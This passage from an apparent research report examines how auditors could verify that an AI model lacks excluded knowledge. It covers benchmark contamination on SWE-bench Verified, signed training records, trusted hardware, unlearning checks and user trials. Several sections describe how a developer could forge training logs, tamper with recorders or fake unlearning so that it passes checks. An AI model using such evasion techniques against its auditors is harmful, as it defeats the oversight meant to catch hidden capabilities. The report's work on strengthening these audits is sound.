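With equally accurate teachers, the new method gave a p-value of about 0.01 on school mathematics problems, compared with 0.09 for the ordinary watermark. It also worked when the student was a different kind of model from the stand-in. A p-value of 0.01 would not be enough to accuse a competitor, particularly if the company had tested many models, but these students had trained on only about 7,500 answers. The signal weakened when the student's training data also included unmarked answers, and it would probably weaken further if another model reworded the text.

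A fingerprint can reveal that a student learned from a given teacher, but not which facts it picked up.

### SWE-bench Verified

Until February 2026, SWE-bench Verified was a standard test of how well AI models write software. It consists of 500 real problems from 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets a description of a problem and the code from before the fix, and has to write a change that passes hidden tests. The human fixes are public, and developers train models on public code.

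OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped using the benchmark. The first sign that a model had seen relevant data came when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One hidden test required a setting called "edit_only", which the task description did not specify. In its written reasoning, the model recalled that the setting had been added to the software around version 4.1.

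OpenAI then ran a more flexible completion test. OpenAI gave GPT-5 the details of each task, including the human fix, and had it question three other models for up to 15 turns. One judge model looked for details that the three models could not have got from the questions, and another checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much. All three models reproduced parts of some tasks or fixes.

The published examples vary in how strong the evidence is. Gemini 3 Flash gave the problem and the exact correction from only the task's identification number. GPT-5.2 had a hint about missing usernames, but its fix also checked for missing passwords, as the human fix did. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment and several lines of code that the fix had deleted, which is weaker evidence because every model receives those lines with the task. OpenAI did not say in how many of the 500 tasks it found strong evidence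 of contamination, so the probe shows that contamination occurred but not how much it raised scores.

Faulty tests made the problem worse. OpenAI had engineers review 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently, and they found serious faults in 59.4 percent. Some tests required a particular function name, and others checked for features missing from the description. A model that remembered the human fix could pass tests that a good programmer would fail. The faulty tasks make up about 16 percent of the benchmark, so a model without inside knowledge that failed all of them could score at most 84 percent. The record was already 80.9 percent.

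Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed". OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, because the same probe had found fewer and milder cases of contamination there and no model had reproduced a complete fix. OpenAI later estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30 percent of the Pro tasks were broken too, and it withdrew the recommendation. By then the best score on Pro's public tasks had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. Comparing the two benchmarks can't show how much of the progress on the older one came from memory, because the Pro tasks are longer and both sets contain many faulty tests.

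## What it would take to verify that knowledge is absent

A single correct answer can show that a model has some excluded knowledge, if the answer is too hard to guess. For example, Talkie named three New Deal laws, which showed that text from after 1930 had reached it. But no number of wrong answers shows that a model lacks a fact, because it may have the fact and fail to produce it when asked that kind of question.

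Asking more questions helps only up to a point. Suppose an auditor thinks a model is equally likely to have a fact or to lack it. Suppose also that, if the model has the fact, there is a 10 percent chance that the auditor's kind of question never brings it out. After an endless series of wrong answers, the probability that the model has the fact is still

(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5) ≈ 9%.

This figure could be lowered by a different kind of test, but not by another thousand questions of the same kind. The amount and kind of evidence needed depend on whether the developer's claim is about documents, the weights or what users can do.

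### Proving which documents the developer used

A finished model is poor evidence of which documents were left out of its training. Membership inference is weak on single texts, and *Detecting Non-Membership in LLM Training Data via Rank Correlations* (2026) points out that failing to detect a dataset doesn't show that the developer left it out. The paper proposes a separate test of non-use that needs only the model's token probabilities. This test works only on whole datasets, so it can't establish that a model was never trained on a particular page.

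The alternative is to record the training as it happens, so an auditor can rerun a few steps from a recorded starting point with the recorded data. Those steps give nearly the same weights each time, differing only by rounding errors. An auditor can't rely on repeating the whole run and comparing the results, because that would cost as much as the original, and *SciCheck* (2026) notes that two honest runs from different random starting weights end with different, equally valid models.

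*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes a protocol for checking a developer's account of what data a model was trained on. Before training, the developer computes a hash of every document, which is a short code that changes completely if one character of the document changes. The hashes and one random number determine the model's starting weights and the order of the documents. The developer saves checkpoints (copies of the weights) during training and later gives them to the auditor with the data and code. If the developer afterwards removes a forbidden document from the declared data, the hashes produce a different order, which no longer fits the checkpoints.

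To check the fit cheaply, the auditor relies on the fact that models briefly remember what they have just read. For a document d and a checkpoint W, the memorization score is

M(d, W) = (average loss on held-out texts) − (loss on d).

If the developer used a document between two checkpoints, its score usually jumps at the second. Checking 1 percent of the documents this way takes about 1.3 percent of the computing power used for training. If something looks wrong between two checkpoints, the auditor can also retrain the model from the first to the second. Choi and colleagues tested the protocol mainly on a GPT-2 model with 124 million weights and also found the memorization effect in Pythia models with up to a billion.

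The protocol has a serious gap when used to verify exclusion, because the auditor can't compute a memorization score for a document that the developer never declared. Retraining can expose undeclared text, but only if the auditor chooses the right stretch of training. In one experiment, extra computer code caused a visible jump in the weights when it made up 5 percent of a stretch, or about 25 million tokens. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that a modest addition in a few places would go undetected, and that the method can't yet detect copyright violations. The protocol also doesn't work for reinforcement learning, because the developer doesn't know the training data in advance.

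Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, keep a signed record of every update to the weights. A program running alongside the training stores fingerprints of the data used in each update and of the weights before and after it. It signs each entry and links it to the previous one, so nobody can change an old entry undetected. It also repeats a random 1 percent of the updates to check that the declared data produce the recorded result. On models with 100 million to 2 billion weights, they report near-certain detection of undeclared text when there was enough of it to plant harmful behaviour. Training the largest model took at most 19 percent longer.

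Smaller amounts are harder to catch. If the program repeats each update with probability q, the chance that it catches at least one of k dishonest updates is

1 − (1 − q)ᵏ.

If the recording program repeated a random 1 percent of updates, it would have a 95 percent chance of catching at least one of 300 dishonest updates. If there were only one, the chance would be 1 percent, and a document that the model reads once affects only one update. The program also runs on the developer's own machines, so the check works only if the developer can't tamper with it. Liu and Sharma made the program hard to read and alter, but they describe this protection as an engineering assumption. Independent machines could repeat the updates instead, and *OVIG* (2026) proposes this for the intervals between checkpoints. Longer intervals require less stored evidence but make it harder to locate a problem precisely.

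Trusted hardware can run software in an isolated area that the machine's owner can't read or change. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), the hardware signs a measurement of the software at launch, and someone elsewhere can trace the signature to the manufacturer. Nvidia has extended this from central processors to the graphics chips used for training.

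In *PAL\*M*, Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026) used such hardware to produce signed statements that a given model came from given data. Large datasets don't fit in the protected memory, so their system hashes each record when the training software reads it and combines the hashes in a way that doesn't depend on their order. This added at most 5.6 percent to the training time of a small GPT-2 and at most 2.3 percent to the fine-tuning time of models with up to 8 billion weights. These figures exclude the overhead of running in protected mode.

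The researchers did not try to defend against physical attacks on the chips, although a dishonest developer usually has the chips in its own building. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) likewise notes that Nvidia did not claim its early version was secure against sophisticated physical tampering.

**Zero-knowledge proofs** let a developer prove a statement about a computation without revealing the data or weights, and the auditor doesn't have to trust the developer's machines. But they are slow to produce. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) lists a system that takes 882 seconds to prove one training step of an image classifier with 10 million weights. At that rate, proving the 18,000 steps of Choi and colleagues' GPT-2 run would take six months, even if each step took no longer for GPT-2, which is twelve times as large. Liu and Sharma cite a newer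 system that needs less than a second per step at 10 million weights, but they still consider such methods too slow to be practical.

Liang and colleagues use a less demanding proof that covers only the finished model. The developer first commits to the model's weights by publishing a code that fixes them without revealing them. The auditor then chooses some texts, and the developer proves how well the model predicts them. For models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights, the parts of the proof that the researchers measured took 41 to 59 seconds. The commitment stops the developer from adjusting the model after seeing the texts, but the proof gives no evidence about the training data.

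| Method | Largest language model tested | Reported cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoints and memorization scores | 1 billion weights | 1.3% of training computation, plus any retraining | Misses small undeclared additions |
| Signed record of every update | 2 billion | Up to 19% more time | The developer might tamper with the recorder |
| Trusted hardware | 124 million (training), 8 billion (fine-tuning) | Up to 5.6% and 2.3% more time | Physical attacks |
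| Zero-knowledge proof of each step | None in these comparisons | From under a second to 15 minutes per step at 10 million weights | Cost |

These records identify documents by their hashes, so the developer doesn't have to publish the text. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes hashes that also cover each example's source and licence. The developer arranges them in a Merkle tree, in which each hash is computed from the ones below it, and publishes only the top hash. To prove that a document is among a billion others, the developer needs to reveal only about 30 hashes, because 2³⁰ is just over a billion. If the tree is sorted, the developer can also prove that a document is missing by revealing the two adjacent entries it would fall between.

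But a copy of a file with one changed comma has a completely different hash. Even a perfect record proves only which files the developer used, so someone still has to find out what they contain.

### How many clean documents are enough

Suppose an auditor reads 300 randomly chosen training documents and finds no excluded material. If a share p of all the documents contained some, the chance of a clean sample of n documents would be

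(1 − p)ⁿ.

If 1 percent of the documents in a collection leaked the excluded knowledge, a random sample of 300 would contain no leaks about 4.9 percent of the time. An auditor who finds no leaks in such a sample can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the leak rate is below 1 percent. A collection of a billion documents could still contain nearly 10 million leaks at that rate. In general, when a random sample of n documents contains no leaks, the 95 percent upper limit on the leak rate is about 3/n.

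| Clean random documents | Upper limit on the leak rate | Leaks still possible in a billion documents |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10 million |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 100,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 1,000 |

Even the last row may not be good enough, since a model could easily learn a fact from a thousand documents. If only one document had leaked, the auditor would have to read 95 percent of the collection to have a 95 percent chance of finding it.

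At one document a minute, reading 3 million would take one person about 25 years of full-time work, so the auditor would need to use a model as a judge. If the judge detects only a share s of the leaks, the limit rises to about 3/(sn). The judge in the Olmo 3 search missed up to 30 percent of one kind of match. If a judge missed 30 percent of leaks, the auditor would have to check about 4.3 million documents and find no leaks to reach a limit of one in a million.

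The auditor must also draw the sample after the developer has committed to the data. Otherwise the developer could replace the documents it knows the auditor will read.

A targeted search can find rare leaks that a random sample would almost certainly miss. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) needed texts that the open model OLMo 2 had not seen. It searched 8.3 tebibytes of the model's training data for any run of at least 40 words that also appeared in a candidate text, and had to replace 156 candidates. The search was exhaustive for long exact copies, but shorter or heavily reworded overlaps may remain. An auditor could add a search by meaning, then use random samples to estimate how much both searches had missed. These methods would still not find facts that can be inferred only by combining several harmless documents.

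### Why unlearning needs an audit of the procedure

With unlearning, the developer admits to having used the data and claims to have removed its effect. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) argue in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that it is meaningless to verify this claim by checking whether training without the data could have produced the new weights, because different data can lead to the same weights.

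The argument depends on how training works. A model learns from a small batch of examples at a time, and each update follows the average of the changes computed from the individual examples. Suppose a model has a single weight. One batch has two examples that would change the weight by 2 and 4, and another has two that would change it by 1 and 5, so both batches change it by 3. If the first batch contains a record that someone wants removed, the developer can rewrite the training log to show the second batch instead. The log then matches a run that never used the record, and the weights are the same as before. If a record counts as unlearned whenever training without it could have produced the same weights, the developer has unlearned this one without changing the model.

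Thudi and colleagues conclude that a developer cannot prove unlearning with either the final weights or a log of checkpoints. The developer can only prove that it carried out a suitable procedure, such as retraining without the record to be unlearned, and an outsider has to be able to audit that procedure.

Forging a log is harder in practice than in the example because a real batch has to match the original on millions or billions of weights at once. In *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024) compared the errors of existing forgeries with the rounding differences between honest repetitions of the same step. The forgeries' errors were often several orders of magnitude larger, so a careful auditor would notice them. The researchers suspect that finding an exact forgery made of valid examples may be computationally infeasible even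 for simple models, but have not proved it.

A better defence is to fix the order of the data before training, as Choi and colleagues do, so the developer can't choose convenient batches later. *zkUnlearner* (2025) instead describes zero-knowledge proofs of the unlearning procedure, with protections against two published ways of forging batches.

Auditors often check only how the unlearned model responds. Zhou, Zhu and Liu (2026), in *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning*, show that a developer can easily pass such checks without unlearning anything. To fake forgetting a whole class of images, they retrained only the last layer of an image classifier so that it seemed confused about that class. To fake forgetting individual images, they left the classifier unchanged and put a filter in front of it, which recognized those images and returned answers the classifier had given for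 similar images outside its training data. Three standard checks, including one based on membership inference, accepted these fakes about 97 percent of the time.

Zhou and colleagues then built a check that tests whether unlearning changed the model's internal activity more on the forgotten images than on similar retained ones. It rejected more than 99 percent of the fakes and was correct about real unlearning in 98.9 percent of cases for classes and 94.9 percent for individual images. But a developer who carried out only three quarters of a request passed 84 percent of the time for classes and 65 percent for individual images.

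The check also detects only that something changed for the right images, which doesn't establish that the knowledge was removed. RMU drastically changes a language model's internal activity but leaves most of the knowledge recoverable, so it might well pass a similar test.

Thudi and colleagues' objection matters most when someone complains about the use of a document. If the goal is to keep a fact out of the weights, even a perfectly audited procedure isn't enough, because the retrained model can learn the fact from a paraphrase.

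### What tests of the weights can show

The most informative test of the weights compares how quickly the model and an oracle learn the excluded subject. If the model learns no faster than the oracle, the test provides no evidence of leftover knowledge.

An auditor who uses fixed pass marks to avoid the expense of an oracle for a large model may fail even a model that never learned the forgotten facts. *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026) tested such pass marks in 45 experimental settings. They limited the damage to retained facts and how much a model could differ from the original after researchers taught it the forgotten facts again. A model properly retrained without those facts met all the requirements in only one setting. The pass marks were too strict for the task, and the researchers could tell this only because they had the retrained model.

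A model could also pass the speed test because it is slow to learn anything. Suppose the oracle needs 80 million tokens to learn the excluded subject and 10 million to learn an unrelated one. The model under test also needs 80 million for the excluded subject, but it needs 40 million for the unrelated one, four times as many as the oracle. If the slowdown is the same for both subjects, the model would otherwise have needed only 20 million tokens for the excluded subject, a quarter of what the oracle needed, so it probably still has some of the knowledge.

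An auditor should therefore always include an unrelated subject for comparison. This doesn't help if the developer has made the model slow to learn only the excluded subject, so the auditor also has to try other ways of training the model and bringing the knowledge out.

Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, found that some models resist relearning because unlearning has ruined them. Their framework, TRIAGE, measures how unlearning changes a model's sensitivity to its weights. For each weight θᵢ and a collection of texts C, they compute

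Fᵢ(C) = average over C of (∂loss/∂θᵢ)²,

which is large if small changes to that weight strongly affect how well the model predicts the texts. They then calculate how far the whole list of values moved during unlearning, as a percentage of its original size. They do this for texts on the forgotten subject, for texts from the same field that the model should still handle well, and for general text.

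Ideally, unlearning would cause a large change on the first group and almost none on the other two. The researchers tested 12 methods on four models with up to 32 billion weights. The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B on WMDP, and its last column gives the rise in accuracy on the forgotten subject after a fixed amount of retraining.

| Methods | Change on forgotten subject | Change on general text | Accuracy regained |
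|---|---|---|---|
| Three that hardly changed the model | 0.03–0.08% | 0.2–0.9% | −0.2 to 0.6 points |
| Five that mainly affected the subject and its field, including RMU | 6.1–7.6% | 0.2–2.2% | 5.9 to 30.2 points |
| Three that damaged the whole model, including gradient ascent | 2.8–14.2% | 11.4–15.3% | 0 to 1.2 points |

The models in the first group regained nothing because they had lost nothing, and those in the third because they had stopped working properly, so an auditor who looked only at the last column might wrongly prefer one of these groups. Of the 12 methods, only RMU changed the forgotten subject more than the rest of its field without damaging the whole model, and the margin was small (7.05 against 6.04 percent). Retraining still brought back 27 points of accuracy.

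TRIAGE can therefore show that a method did nothing or did too much, but it can't confirm that the knowledge was removed. Across the models the researchers retrained, a larger change on the forgotten subject went with more recovery. Ataee and Triantafillou stress that a change in sensitivity may mean that the model has lost the knowledge, suppressed it, or now handles it differently. A small change is also ambiguous. Most methods hardly changed the models on TOFU, but that might be enough to remove a few facts recently added by fine-tuning.

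### Why a claim about use must name tools and effort

The claim "Users cannot get this knowledge from the model" is too vague to test. Whether it is true may depend on whether users can only type questions or can also add documents, connect a search engine or fine-tune the weights. It also depends on how long they try and how much they already know.

A testable claim must specify the kind of user, their access to the model, their tools, the time and money allowed, and the task. It also needs a comparison with similar people who have the same tools but not the model, to measure what the model adds.

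The sampling limit applies to these trials too. If 60 teams try a task and all fail, the success rate for similar teams is below about 5 percent, with 95 percent confidence. Up to about 50 in a thousand such teams might therefore succeed. Real attackers may also be more skilled than the testers, or share a trick once one of them finds it.

A claim that knowledge is absent goes out of date quickly, because new web pages appear and search tools improve. The developer would have to repeat the trials whenever the product or its tools changed significantly.

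### A layered protocol

No single method covers all three goals, but an auditor could combine them:

| Stage | What happens | What could still escape |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | The developer defines the excluded knowledge and commits to the data, their order and the code | Knowledge that nobody thought to list |
| During training | A signed record or trusted hardware covers every stage, including fine-tuning, and the auditor has random updates repeated | A few undeclared updates, or tampering with the recorder |
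| Check of the data | The auditor searches all of the data by wording and meaning, then has a judge read millions of random documents | Rare leaks, and facts that follow only from several documents |
| Check of the weights | The developer commits to the final weights, and only then does the auditor choose questions and retraining tests | Knowledge that none of the tests brings out |
| Check of the product | Testers try to complete the task with named tools and a fixed budget | More capable attackers, and new material on the web |

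The order matters because each commitment prevents the developer from adapting to the next test. The stages must also involve the same model. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) warns of "gluing" attacks, in which a developer presents parts of different training runs as one. Chantasantitam and colleagues' signed statements can form a chain from data preparation to the answers users receive, which would also show that the product runs the model the auditor tested.

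A developer who passed every stage could make a claim like this:

- We trained the model on the data we committed to, with fewer than 300 undeclared updates.
- Fewer than one in a million of the documents state the excluded facts in a form that our reviewers would recognize.
- With up to 300 million tokens of fine-tuning, the model learned the facts no faster than a comparison model that never had them, and it learned an unrelated subject at a normal speed.
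- Teams with web search and a week to work succeed at the task less than 5 percent of the time.

This is much weaker than saying that the model lacks the knowledge. The first, second and fourth statements each come with 95 percent confidence, so the confidence that all three are true could be as low as 85 percent. The third statement depends on which training methods the auditor tried. For an open-weight model, the fourth provides little evidence about an attacker with a larger budget.

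No developer seems to have published evidence for all four statements about one model. Developers can't yet verify the first for the largest models, because Liu and Sharma's records cover models with up to 2 billion weights and nobody has shown that they would work at a hundred times that size.
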